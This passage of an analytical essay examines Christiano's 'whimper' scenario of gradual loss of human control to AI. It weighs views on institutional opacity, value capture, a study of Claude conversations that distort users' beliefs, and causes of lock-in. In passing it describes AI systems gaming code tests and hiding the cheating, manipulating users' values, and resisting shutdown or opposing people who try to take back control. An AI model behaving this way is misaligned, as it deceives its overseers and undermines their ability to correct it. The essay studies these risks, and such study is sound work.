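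Other evidence required no knowledge of how a precinct classified its reports. Emergency rooms in the city recorded 25,181 visits for assault in 1999 and 47,779 in 2006, a rise of 90%, while the police reported a substantial decline. Anyone could see from those two sets of figures that something might be wrong. This is knowledge of the world, and it would be just as useful for checking an automated police service.

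The police department refused to show its written crime reports to Mark Pomerantz, a former federal prosecutor who chaired the city's anti-corruption commission. The mayor did not overrule the department, and Pomerantz resigned. The police unions publicly alleged manipulation in 2004, ten years after CompStat began. Clarke is right that people inside a human institution can expose it, but here that took years and depended on individuals who risked their careers. An automated service would have no insider like Schoolcraft to expose it. It might keep complete logs of its decisions, which no police department of the 1990s did, but someone would still have to be able to read them.

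### Replacing people or replacing institutions

Rohin Shah questioned the comparison in a comment on Clarke's essay. He wrote that machine learning systems are "way more interpretable than humans", so replacing individual people with them should not make an institution much harder to understand. A single system that replaced a whole institution would probably be less interpretable than the institution, but Shah guessed that the whimper story was closer to replacing individual people.

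Another commenter, Ofer, thought Shah had compared the wrong things. Researchers may find it easier to study the numbers inside a neural network than the cells in a brain, but this doesn't help much with Clarke's question. It is easier to understand why a newspaper editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post, especially since one can ask the editor or other editors. Ofer was talking about the reasons for one decision and Shah about internal computations, so both could be right.

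Ofer then turned to the behaviour of institutions, adding that trouble could arise even if AI systems replaced people one at a time. A system advising a chief executive might interact with one advising a regulator in ways that are very hard to interpret, perhaps without any recognisable channel of communication. Shah thought this possible but unlikely, because developers would probably train AI systems to communicate in natural language and behave in vaguely human-like ways. Ofer doubted that such systems could compete at tasks like choosing posts for a feed or updating prices at Walmart, where rivals would optimise directly for users' time or for profit.

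Shah's forecast about language has held up fairly well. The most capable systems today are language models, and people can ask them for their reasons. But their answers may not describe what actually produced the decision, as the example of the human simulator suggests. Ofer's examples also remain reasonable, because a system can rank posts without explaining itself.

Shah also thought that by the time AI systems replace whole institutions, people are probably far past the point where they could do anything about the future. How well people understand the systems matters only while they can still prevent failure, and he expected AI to be replacing individuals at that stage. If so, the worst opacity in the story comes too late to cause the loss of control.

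Clarke admitted to thinking of whole institutions and agreed that the story felt closer to replacing people. But Clarke was not sure that an institution would stay interpretable after its staff changed. Human organisations are built around learning, with people starting at the bottom and gaining trust as they acquire skills. An AI "CEO" could instead copy its parameters to the "intern". Competition might push firms towards any arrangement that worked better for AI systems, even if people found it harder to follow.

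Shah accepted most of this, though he expected firms to copy something like a graduate in a particular subject rather than a chief executive. His best argument that AI systems would stay interpretable was that systems of roughly human ability would still need to divide work into separate parts, and that an organisation of such parts should be about as understandable as one made of people. He called this "not a particularly strong argument". A weaker form of Clarke's original contrast still holds, since automation could make an institution harder to question without making every system in it harder to understand than the person it replaced.

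### Could an automated economy be easier to understand?

In his 2021 critique, Ngo argued that automation might make the economy easier to understand. He said that many of today's key economic variables are "totally opaque to central planners", and that a highly automated economy would let planners track far more metrics and analyse them with machine learning. His example was Google search, which has given people much better access to information even though its makers optimise it mainly for easily measured results.

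Ngo also thought that the story required people to understand the economy so poorly that they failed to notice a disaster. Confusion about parts of it wouldn't be enough. He allowed that this might happen if whole sections of the economy barely involved humans, but he doubted that AI systems able to run such sections would limit themselves to short-term metrics.

That last step is part of the reading he later partly withdrew, since Christiano's systems can have goals that extend far beyond the next quarter. The point about better data is good and doesn't depend on it. Governments today estimate output and employment from samples, get the figures weeks or months late, and then revise them. An automated economy could report every shipment as it happened.

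But more data mostly improves knowledge of the world. In the invented city, planners might see the position of every patrol at every minute and discover that patrols had stopped visiting one district. In an ordinary police department, they could then ask the station commander why. In the automated one, they would learn of the change sooner but might have no one to ask. They could use machine learning to analyse the pattern, as Ngo suggests, and it might well explain the change. They would then need a reason to trust the analysis, such as being able to check it or understanding the system that produced it.

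Better data could also help people understand how institutions behave, because people inside one firm often can't see patterns that span thousands of them. An automated economy might therefore be easier than today's to describe as a whole, but harder to explain in any particular case. Ngo's claim is a stronger objection to a version of the story like Pace's, in which people see only good news, than to one in which they see a great deal but can't say why any of it happens.

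### A world that few people understand

Christiano described such a world in a February 2023 talk on how misaligned AI could take over. In his scenario, AI systems design and run factories, warehouses and data centres, write the large majority of code, handle complicated lawsuits and do most trading before anything bad happens. He said that "very few humans" would understand the most important domains. The setting is much like the one in Part I, although he was explaining a takeover rather than the whimper story.

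An audience member asked why this would be new, since most people already fail to understand most things. Christiano largely agreed. He said that if he were shown an Amazon warehouse, he could explain little more than that it somehow delivers things. Even a data centre feels to him a bit like a living creature, because it somehow recovers when someone damages it. He trusts that the people who run these places make decisions that serve goals he likes. The future he described differs because "there is no human who knows what's going on really".

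Today, someone who doesn't understand how a warehouse works can find a manager who does, and a court can order that manager to testify. Specialists can also check one another's work. When only AI systems understand the warehouse, people have to rely on those systems for explanations. Christiano expected AI systems to do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, including in law enforcement and war.

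He also expected the lack of understanding to change how people train AI. The less time they have to understand the details of a decision, the more they will let the system act and see what happens. He compared this to breeding an organism, where the breeder looks at how well it does, not how it makes decisions. The comparison supports the argument from the two police services, because breeding for results selects whatever produces them.

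In Christiano's example of where this could lead, a system learns to write code that breaks the tests people use to judge it, and people respond with a low reward. The system might learn to stop cheating, or it might learn to make sure that nobody discovers the cheating. Either lesson would avoid the penalty, and he thought it "very unclear" which one training would produce. A programmer who understood exactly how the system had come to cheat would be better able to correct it than one who could only punish the result.

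Even so, Christiano said that it is "not inherently bad" for only AI systems to understand something, and that his optimistic futures also include AI systems that keep one another in check. When an audience member objected, he agreed that people would understand AI better if there were fewer systems and more human work went into deploying each one. But he added that removing almost any single factor in the talk would still leave some risk. On his account, not knowing how AI systems get their results makes it harder to find out whether they deserve trust and to intervene if they don't. A warehouse that no human understands could still serve people well if the systems running it were trying to.

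## The view that people lose their grasp of what they value

How well an automated warehouse or police service serves people depends partly on what they want. Residents of the undecided city can look up every crime and every rule their police service follows, but they still can't say whether the city has become a better place. Some readers think this is the main loss in the whimper story.

Their view usually combines several claims. Suppose the police service proposes a camera on every street, and the residents must vote on it:

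- One woman could say of any particular street whether she wants a camera there, but can't turn her answers into a rule for the service to follow. She can't write her values down as an objective.
- A man who has never lived with cameras has no idea how much he would mind them. He doesn't yet know his values.
- Another woman used to work out what she thought by arguing with her neighbours at public meetings. The service now floods those meetings with messages designed to win votes. She has lost the conditions for working out her values.
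- An older man cared a great deal about privacy until ten years of reassuring messages wore that away. His values have changed.

Only the woman who lost her meetings and the man who stopped caring about privacy have lost anything, since people could never write their values down in full and many have never known exactly what they want. The remedies differ too. The undecided man needs time, and perhaps a trial with a few cameras. The older man wants no remedy, because the cameras now suit him.

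### What Christiano wrote about values

*What failure looks like* states that people can't write their values down as an objective, so they have to build "proxies for what we care about" instead. It also assumes that people don't yet know all of their values, since Bob needs help deciding how to vote.

Christiano's essay gives partial support to the claim that people lose the conditions for working out their values. It says human reasoning will become "weaker and weaker compared to" reasoning built by trial and error. Human reasoning could weaken in this relative sense without getting worse, just as a chess player who starts losing to a computer may be playing as well as ever. But the essay also describes laws that succeed through convincing stories about what is important, and police who manipulate citizens. Someone surrounded by such stories would probably reason worse, as well as have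 less influence.

The essay never says that people's values change, and readers supplied most of the case that they do. Its last sentence about values describes "our current values" as surviving as one force among many, which means they are outweighed. Manipulated consumers might come to want different things, but the victims Christiano describes in any detail, the investors and the citizens, end up with false beliefs.

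### Values that nobody can write down

Neth's forthcoming philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a mathematical model, introduced by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in 2020, of what happens when people can't specify their values. The model describes the world by *n* features, such as how happy people are and how much beauty there is. A true utility function *u* depends on all *n* features, while a proxy for *u* depends on only *k* of them, with *k* < *n*. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a lowest possible value.

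If an optimiser maximises the proxy and settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the optimiser could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes.

Neth gives an example with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True utility is *x* + *y*, neither feature can fall below zero, and the available states are those where 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. In the best state, *x* and *y* are both about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. An optimiser that counts only happiness ends at *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a total of about 4.25. A society that started with 3 of each falls from 6 to 4.25, but one that started with 2 of each ends up slightly better off, rising from 4 to 4.25, even though it has no beauty left.

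Neth uses the second society as a counterexample to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's claim that, under a certain condition, too much optimisation always ends up doing harm. The example meets their condition, but the society still gains because beauty can't fall below zero. Their theorem also does not cover how long the process takes.

In this model, *u* never changes. The people in the first society might know, and be able to say, that they preferred what they had before, but the proxy still harms them. The model therefore supports Christiano's claim about proxies but not the view that people lose their grasp of what they value.

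Jan Kulveit, commenting on the 2019 essay, offered a reason for some optimism. Human values might be a complicated combination of easily measured goals and detailed models of the world, in which case proxies could capture much of what people care about. Kulveit was unsure, and thought such proxies might stop matching human values as AI systems grew more powerful.

Neth and Kulveit both assume that a proxy has something definite to capture. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, considers goals that are unclear or in conflict. People want schools to prepare children for jobs, make them curious, turn them into informed citizens and give them satisfying lives. These results take decades to appear, the people who set priorities seldom discuss them, and some conflict with others. A test score can't stand in for a goal that the school board hasn't settled. Manheim recommends structured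 discussion and compromise, and thinks that a metric built on incompatible goals is often worse than none. If that is right, a society that doesn't yet know its values depends heavily on being able to discuss them.

### Wei Dai on values in unfamiliar conditions

Wei Dai has pressed the problem of values more than any other commenter. In the essay, Christiano credits Dai with sharpening one of its main contrasts, between persuading someone and helping them find out what is true.

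In other forum posts, Dai argued that AI designers shouldn't assume humans are safe. A machine learning model often fails on data unlike its training data, and human values may fail in the same way. People formed their moral intuitions in a narrow range of situations. AI could put them in new situations, or give them new powers, faster than their moral thinking can develop. This could happen even if the AI system is trying to help and nobody is manipulating anyone.

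Dai's example is a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have evolved by accident. The player has to decide whether to shut it down. Shutting it down may be acceptable if the player saves the game first, but then it is unclear whether the player must ever resume it. It may also matter whether identical creatures are living in another copy of the game. Leaving the game running is not a safe default either, because it may use resources that could do more good elsewhere. Few people would trust their intuitions about such cases.

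One reader took the opposite view, that reflection is the dangerous part. A person may believe a grand theory that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, and only a gut feeling that this is wrong may stop them. Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong, and later suggested using instinct and reflection to check each other. The disagreement matters for the whimper story because Dai's view implies that people would need to protect their time and good conditions for thinking, while the reader's view implies that they would need to protect their feelings from tampering.

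Dai also worried that AI might speed up some kinds of intellectual progress more than others. If technology advances quickly and philosophy slowly, people will have to make enormous decisions before they know what they want. This is the best argument that not yet knowing one's values, which does little harm in ordinary life, could become catastrophic.

### The exchange between Dai and Christiano

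Dai's comment on the 2019 essay listed five scenarios that did not fit the story or that it made hard to see. Three of them concern values:

- "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane." Here AI systems spread ideas so manipulative that people can no longer think straight.
- Groups of people leave to colonise the universe with their own AI systems. Each builds the utopia it happens to favour, and some of these are terrible.
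- People or AI systems fix their values too early. AI systems may find it easier to merge if their goals are fixed, and people may want to protect their values from manipulation. The AI systems then carry out a version of human values that is terrible by the standard of people's true values.

Christiano replied that these problems were "not related to intent alignment per se", although AI systems that try to do what their operators want might help solve them. He treated Dai's other two scenarios, a single AI gaining control of the economy and a sudden takeover, as developments that would make his own story worse. He was only trying to describe what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment.

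Dai thought this was backwards. To Dai, an economy run by one AI seemed like a separate problem, whereas mass manipulation was "kind of an extreme case" of machine learning helping people get what they can measure. Dai asked whether people should act differently depending on how they classify a problem. Christiano didn't answer in that thread.

Both classifications can be defended, because the same manipulation can come about in two ways. Suppose a campaign will do anything to win Bob's vote and asks its AI system to get it. The system wears down Bob's attachment to everything that Alice opposes. It did what the campaign wanted, so it was aligned with the campaign, and better alignment would only have made it more obedient. Now suppose a charity wants to help Bob think, but can only train its system on whether he reports feeling sure of his choice. The system learns to make him feel sure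 by wearing down the same attachments. This is a failure of intent alignment, and it belongs in the whimper story.

So Dai's question has a practical answer. Solving intent alignment would stop the charity's system from manipulating Bob, but it wouldn't stop the campaign's system. Rules about persuasion might restrain the campaign, but the charity still wouldn't know how to build what it wanted.

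Dai's scenarios also show a conflict between two of the claims about values. Someone who fears that AI will change people's values has a reason to lock in those values now, perhaps by building them into AI systems that can't be altered. Someone who thinks people don't yet know their values has a strong reason not to, because people may lock in the wrong ones. Saying only that people "lose touch with their values" hides the possibility that protecting against one danger could bring about the other.

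### Can an optimiser change what people want?

Clarke includes changed values in the whimper story when explaining how it could lead to lock-in. Clarke writes that as AI systems get better at persuasion, they will eventually be able to "manipulate human values and our ability to perceive the world", and suggests they could do this through very addictive video games and very persuasive media or education. This would explain lock-in unusually well, because people who have come to like their situation won't try to reverse it.

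Clarke limits the claim, noting that a police service with modest resources that tries only to minimise complaints before the end of the day wouldn't mount a long campaign to reshape public opinion. Clarke's example of such a campaign is advertising that convinces people that complaining is pointless. But that advertising would change a belief, and the people it convinced would want to stop crime as much as before. Unlike people who had stopped caring about crime, they would start complaining again if they learned that complaints worked.

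Clarke cites a present-day case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that social media algorithms built to maximise clicks learn users' preferences and also change them to make the users more predictable. People with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithms push people towards extremes. Russell names the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

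This hypothesis is disputed, and the passage Clarke quotes describes a mechanism without measuring it. A feed could fill up with extreme posts because some users already liked them. Training may also not reward the algorithm for changing users' future tastes if it learns only to predict the next click. But if its owners tried many ranking rules and kept the one that brought in the most clicks over a year, they could unintentionally favour a rule that changes people. Russell himself allows that there may be articles that only committed centrists click on, which would make centrists predictable too.

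The story has spread further than the evidence for it. The reviewer niplav recalled hearing about a recommender system that drove users to political extremism to increase viewing time, but couldn't find a source. Niplav also suspected that something like Dai's mass insanity was already under way, because many acquaintances seemed addicted to the internet. Niplav said this was an intuition, not the result of research.

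Even proof that users had shifted towards extreme posts would not show whether their values had changed. A user who starts clicking on angry posts about crime may have come to believe that crime is rising, may care more about punishment, or may find the posts hard to ignore. To show that a feed changes values, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to different feeds and ask what they care about before and afterwards, separately from what they believe is happening.

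The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues don't settle this question, because they measured agreement with political statements, which mixes beliefs with values. Someone who comes to favor building more prisons may have learned that prisons cut crime, or may care less about prisoners. Telling the models to argue with facts and evidence worked best, which suggests that much of the change in agreement came from changed beliefs. This isn't proof, because a fact can also draw a person's attention to something they then start to care about.

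### Value capture

Values can also change when nobody is trying to change them. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes how a relative's friends wore Fitbits, which count steps, on a long European holiday. They skipped the opera because it involved too little walking and cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily goal. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The Fitbits gave them a clear count of their steps but no measure of art or friendship.

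Nguyen defines value capture by three conditions. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings present them with an explicit version of some value, usually simplified or expressed as a number. That version then comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life without being modified. Nguyen describes this last step as "the simplified version takes over" in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026).

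People can use a metric without losing their grasp of what they value. Someone who counts steps for three months, then gives up the device if they don't feel any healthier, is still judging the metric by what they care about.

Nguyen's main case comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law school rankings published by *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings, schools had different missions, such as training corporate lawyers or serving poor communities nearby, and applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants in the online discussions Espeland and Sauder studied seemed to assume they should attend the highest-ranked school that would take them.

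Nguyen acknowledges that some of those applicants were only being practical, because employers also read the rankings. Online discussions aren't enough to fully distinguish them from applicants who had come to care about rank for its own sake. Nguyen applies the term "value capture" only to the students and attributes the schools' behaviour to bad incentives, since a dean who drops a school's mission because donations fall when the school's rank does may value that mission as much as ever.

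Value capture covers two of the claims about values. Sometimes a metric replaces a value that a person already held, so their values change. In other cases the person is still working out what they want, and the metric gives them a shortcut. For example, an applicant who would once have spent months thinking about her career now consults a list, and so misses a chance to work out what she values.

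Some people whose values have been captured would deny that anything had changed. Nguyen imagines an academic who still says that truth and understanding matter most, but who judges each article by how often others cite it. Nguyen calls this application capture because the metric changes how the person applies a value but not how they describe it. A survey of the academic's values would find no change.

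Nguyen argues that this can harm people even when they choose it, because people do better with values that they have adjusted to their own lives. Nguyen was miserable trying to climb ever harder rocks, but began to enjoy climbing after switching to elegant routes. A metric rules out that kind of adjustment, because an institution needs everyone to count the same thing in the same way. Nguyen doesn't rest the argument on lost autonomy, and accepts that the trade is sometimes worth making. Many people buy a Fitbit to motivate themselves, and the game designer Jane McGonigal praises such devices for making dull tasks fun.

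The old English hide shows what is lost when measures have to be uniform. A hide was the amount of land that would support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country. That made it a good measure of what people cared about, but only someone who knew the area could apply it. Distant officials needed the acre, which is the same size everywhere but doesn't measure whether the land can support a family.

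Groups can do this to themselves, as Nguyen found when the humanities departments at his university organised to defend their budgets. They needed demands that administrators could track, and settled on 5% more teaching posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen also wanted to push for creative work, but the group had no measure of creativity. He calls this value swamping. Discussing values together may therefore protect them less than people hope, because a large discussion also favours whatever is easy to count.

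None of these cases requires AI, but value capture would change the whimper story considerably. In Christiano's version, proxies diverge from what people care about. If people adopt the proxies as their values, they see no divergence, and only someone who remembers the old values sees a loss. Residents of the invented city might start out wanting less crime and end up wanting fewer crime reports. They would then have no interest in a household survey that found 900 crimes.

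### Moral judgements handed to an AI system

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on AI and people's value judgements. They studied conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. In their framework, an AI system can disempower a person by giving them false beliefs, leading them to value judgements that aren't true to their own values, or leading them to act against those values.

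They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince the person that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure the person into agreeing that economic needs come first, without misstating any facts. Or it might draft a public comment for someone too busy to write one, and misstate their position.

The researchers took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed plainly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one step of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard when there are only four steps.

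Most of the ratings concern potential for harm, which for value judgements means that the user hands moral questions over to the AI. Users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, and the users seldom pushed back.

Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. Potential rated moderate or severe appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

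The team also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and taken actions they regretted in 0.018% (roughly 270). They found no case of a distorted value judgement.

That zero is weak evidence that none occurred. Researchers can often recognise a false belief from outside, for example when a user breaks off contact with relatives over an imaginary conspiracy. Most of the users identified this way still held the belief. There is no similar way to check a value judgement. The researchers could find a distorted one only if the user noticed it and said so in the same conversation, and a person whose values had changed would have no reason to.

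A higher number would not have shown changed values either. In this framework, a person whose judgement is distorted still has the values that the judgement departs from, so they are more like Nguyen's academic than the man who stopped caring about privacy. The study is best at measuring how much people let an AI do their moral thinking. This is relevant to whether they keep the conditions for working out their values, although asking for advice can also be part of working them out.

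Sharma and colleagues read the whimper story as one in which people can no longer see the state of the world accurately or "evaluate it in accordance with their values". This reading adds a failure of judgement that Christiano only hints at, but Sharma and colleagues don't say that the values themselves have changed.

Sharma and colleagues also mention some smaller experiments. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became less willing to repair the relationship. These people may have valued the relationship less, or may only have become convinced they were right. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions people expressed in their text. Sharma and colleagues class this as a distorted action, because a text can misstate what its writer thinks.

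Their own data contain a closer parallel to Christiano's argument about measurement. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of approving ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when conversations showed signs of a distorted value judgement or action, often because the user had expressed regret. Unlike the main sample, this one included conversations that the classifier marked as actual distortions of value judgement. A rating at the end of a chat is quick and easy to collect, but it seems to reward an assistant for telling people what to think until they realize they object to it.

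The share of rated conversations that had potential for harm also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or only the kind of user who leaves a rating had changed.

It is less clear whether training on approval would make this worse. The team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which an AI might take over a user's judgement, kept the 360 most likely to lead an AI to do so, and generated 32 answers to each. They then chose among the answers using a preference model, which developers use to score answers during training. This did not make answers that took over the user's judgement much more or much less common. The developers had trained the preference model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, and its scores did not favour answers that took over the user's judgement as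 strongly as the users' own ratings would suggest.

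## The view that people lose influence even if they understand

In a fourth version of the invented city, residents have all the understanding that the other three lacked. Their household survey finds the 900 crimes, their engineers can explain every rule the police service follows, and they agree that they want fewer people robbed, regardless of the reported figures. They would like to replace the service but can't, because the city no longer has any human officers and its largest employers have promised to leave the day the council switches the service off.

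Some readers think the whimper story is about a society like this powerless city. In their view, people lose control over the future whether or not they understand what is happening, and any loss of knowledge is at most a side effect.

### A smaller share of a richer world

Christiano came close to this view in his 2021 discussion with Ngo. Ngo had argued that powerful AI should help people steer the future in many ways, and Christiano agreed. But he wrote that human steering is "basically the only game in town" for now. Once AI systems can steer too, he expected human reasoning to "lose out in relative terms" because the automated reasoners will get the same benefits as people, even if those benefits are enormous.

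Ngo answered that Christiano still had to show that the harms would outweigh the benefits. He would have made the same complaint to someone warning a few centuries ago that human muscle was about to lose out to machines. Christiano saw a difference, because he couldn't think of a way for physical power to serve some long-term goals and not others. A steam engine, for example, can haul stone for a hospital or a prison. But automated reasoning may be easier to apply to some long-term goals than to others, in which case it would affect which goals win. He considered the balance of harms and benefits "pretty irrelevant" to his claim, which was about relative influence over the very long term.

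He described to Ngo a process in which those who pursue easily measured goals come to control a growing share of resources.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how people could lose influence even if they understand what is happening. Suppose people direct 90% of a society's wealth towards what they care about, and AI systems direct the other 10% towards proxies. The human part grows by 3% a year and the AI part by 6%. After *t* years, the human share is 90 × 1.03^*t* / (90 × 1.03^*t* + 10 × 1.06^*t*). After a century, people have 19 times as much wealth as they started with, but their share has fallen from 90% to 34%. After two centuries, they have 369 times as much, but their share is below 3%. Anyone could foresee this decline from the accounts. The calculation assumes nobody tries to stop it, for example by taxing the AI part, so it doesn't establish that the loss is permanent.

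In another forum discussion, Shah described what he usually imagines when Part I happens without Part II. Everyone alive leads a great life but has little control over the future. From moment to moment this world is better than today's, and the people in it can still have love, honour and justice. But they don't decide what happens to the resources beyond Earth. Shah thought that if value adds up across everyone who might ever live, more than 99% of the future's potential value would be lost.

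Shah had mentioned this picture to about six people interested in AI safety, and none of them shared it. They found Part I convincing as a story about a world that is worse from moment to moment. Another participant then quoted a comment by Christiano that supports Shah. Christiano wrote that AI probably still increases people's absolute wealth, and that this is a problem "because we care about our fraction of influence over the future".

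Christiano's way of measuring risk also fits Shah's picture. In his AXRP interview, Christiano said that he often thinks of existential risk as the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost, with no sharp line between drastic and moderate losses. By that measure, humanity can lose an enormous amount even if people live well and don't feel the loss, because they no longer decide anything.

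It is less clear that they would go on living well. Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's essay, thought people would be so bad at defending their resources against AI systems that they wouldn't keep even a tiny fraction. Clarke left the matter open and listed four possible outcomes:

- Humans become vastly less powerful than AI systems and slowly go extinct, as some insects do today.
- Disease and ageing are gone, but people have no real freedom or understanding of the world and spend their lives in addictive virtual realities.
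- Life is better than today, but human values are one force among many and people can use only 1% of the resources within reach.
- Life is much better than today, because people corrected the proxies along the way and captured much of what they value.

People lack understanding only in the world of virtual realities. Clarke thought Christiano probably had in mind the world where people can use 1% of the resources, but couldn't see why that world was the most likely.

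### Which causes of lock-in require ignorance?

The city stays powerless only if something prevents its residents from taking back control. Clarke proposed five causes of such lock-in: collective action problems, regulatory capture, genuine ambiguity, dependency and opposition.

A collective action problem arises when each person or institution does better by using AI, even though they would all do better if they agreed to limit it. Clarke imagines a police chief who understands that minimising reported crime has perverse results. If the chief stops minimising it, reported crime will probably rise and the chief's career will suffer. A company that refuses to use AI may likewise understand why its competitors are overtaking it.

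Regulatory capture can also happen when people understand the problem. A chief executive who profits from AI systems with bad proxies has a reason to lobby against restrictions, and may lobby harder the better they understand what the restrictions would cost. Clarke cites Facebook, which spent $17 million on lobbying in 2019 even though it knew about the problems that weak data protection and viral misinformation had caused around the 2016 American election.

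Genuine ambiguity, by contrast, requires people to be unsure about something. They may know all the present facts and still not know whether AI systems will serve them well in fifty years, or how much they would mind if the systems didn't. Clarke adds that those who think things are going well can point to rising figures, while their opponents may have only a vague sense that the world isn't as good as it could be. AI could make agreement even harder by spreading misinformation, which wouldn't have to convince anyone as long as it divided the attention of the people trying to work out what was wrong.

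Clarke uses electricity to illustrate dependency. Suppose researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse than it could have been. Clarke would expect people to modify the grid and try to discredit the research, but not to give up electricity. Engineers' thorough understanding of the grid wouldn't make it any easier to do without. Clarke also expects deskilling. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, societies would save money by closing medical and law schools. People would then forget how to do the work, though they could still be well aware that they had forgotten.

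Clarke's fifth cause is opposition to people who try to take influence back. One form depends on ignorance. AI systems may do so well on their proxies that people never realise anything is wrong, or they may manipulate people's values and perceptions. The other form is open resistance, which could defeat people even if they know about it. For example, switching off a police system may make people feel less safe for a while, so a system that maximises their reported sense of security has a reason to prevent it. Clarke suggests that a general AI might divide people's attention among many issues, cut funding for research on better systems, or undermine the leaders of the opposition.

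So ambiguity is the only cause that always requires people to lack knowledge, and even ambiguity doesn't require anyone to deceive them. Shah, who summarised Clarke's essay for a newsletter, said dependency and opposition captured his own reasons for expecting lock-in. He thought the other causes were less important but still relevant.

Clarke's historical examples also support this view. Electricity companies kept burning fossil fuels after the evidence for climate change was clear, because any company that stopped would have lost out to its competitors. The comparison is limited, though, because climate damage is permanent for physical reasons, and nothing comparable would make bad AI systems permanent. Early farming may have made people less healthy, yet farmers outnumbered hunter-gatherers and displaced them. A band of hunter-gatherers could have understood this and still had to choose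 between farming and losing its land.

### What the Māori chiefs knew

Clarke's closest comparison is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769, Māori were the only people living there. By 1872 the British had a great deal of influence over the country's future, and Clarke writes that Māori values have since been one influence among many, "and not even a particularly strong one". Christiano had used almost the same words about human values at the end of the whimper story. Shah found the comparison surprisingly good.

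The chiefs' understanding probably changed over the century. Those who traded for muskets had good reason to, even if they foresaw what would follow. The Musket Wars devastated tribes without guns, so a chief who refused to trade would have left his people exposed to their neighbours. Metal tools also made the tribes richer at first. This part of the story is much like the case of the police chief, and it doesn't depend on ignorance.

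The Treaty of Waitangi, signed in 1840, is harder to classify. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version, and Clarke says they knew the treaty would bring more settlers. Under the English version, the chiefs gave up sovereignty, but under the Māori version they gave up *kāwanatanga*, often translated as governance, and kept *rangatiratanga*, or chieftainship. So a chief could have expected more settlers without knowing that the British would claim he had given up sovereignty.

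Land sales also involved false beliefs. According to Clarke, the British bought over 30% of New Zealand in 1848 for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money, and broke agreements about how they would use the land. A seller might have understood the price but been deceived about the buyer's plans. More settlers could then arrive and dominate an economy based on farming.

By the 1860s, the loss of control was much easier to see. The New Zealand Settlements Act of 1863 let the government confiscate land, and many Māori fought the British in the New Zealand Wars. They understood that they were losing influence, but understanding it did not restore what they had lost.

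The case is therefore good evidence that people can go on losing influence after they understand what is happening. It is weaker evidence that understanding would have made no difference earlier, when the settlers were few and the chiefs had more power to refuse them. Clarke doesn't discuss what individual chiefs foresaw, which probably varied.

### Does lock-in require AI systems that seek power?

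The British wanted land and control, and used force to get them. A forum commenter called Mau argued that the whimper story also needs someone or something that wants control. In Mau's view, none of Clarke's causes would make the situation permanent unless the AI systems seek power, for example by stopping people from changing them.

Mau considered each of the five causes. Dependency makes AI hard to give up, but people may only need to improve it. For example, banning social media would be very hard, but YouTube changed its recommendation system, which at first maximised clicks, so that it learned from human feedback. Collective action problems and ambiguity already exist, and Mau saw no reason why they should get much worse over hundreds of years if AI systems didn't seek power. If regulatory capture leaves companies with bad values in control, the problem lies with the people who run them,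 and intent alignment wouldn't solve it. The fifth cause, opposition by the AI systems themselves, is a way of seeking power.

Christiano largely agreed. He too regarded catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, which he thought was "the main way the problem is locked in". Without such power-seeking, he expected people to find it hard to use AI for tasks that lack quick feedback, such as improving governance. He compared this to failures of the education system and called it a missed opportunity, not an existential risk in itself.

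His concession brings the two parts of the 2019 essay closer together, since Part II is about systems that seek influence. He had already told Ngo that the whimper might end in something abrupt unless people were too disorganised to fight back. He thought such disorganisation was fairly likely if a catastrophe happened at all.

Mau's objection doesn't show that people must lose their understanding. In the powerless city, the police service could use its control of the courts to cancel a vote against it, and the residents could see it happening. But if AI systems *don't* seek power, Mau expects a good outcome because people could still identify and fix problems. YouTube's engineers could see that clicks were a poor target. If future engineers can't see such flaws, a bad system might stay in place even if it doesn't resist being changed. Lost understanding could then lead to lock-in, though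 by a different route from the one Christiano considered most important.

Clarke also thought people's prospects would be better with limited systems than with general ones. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, expected companies and governments to build general systems anyway, because systems that can make long-term plans bring large economic, political and military gains. The people who deploy them would benefit in the short term, even if the systems eventually destroyed everything that humans value. If Kosoy is right, people might knowingly create the power-seeking systems that Mau's argument requires.

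### When institutions no longer need people

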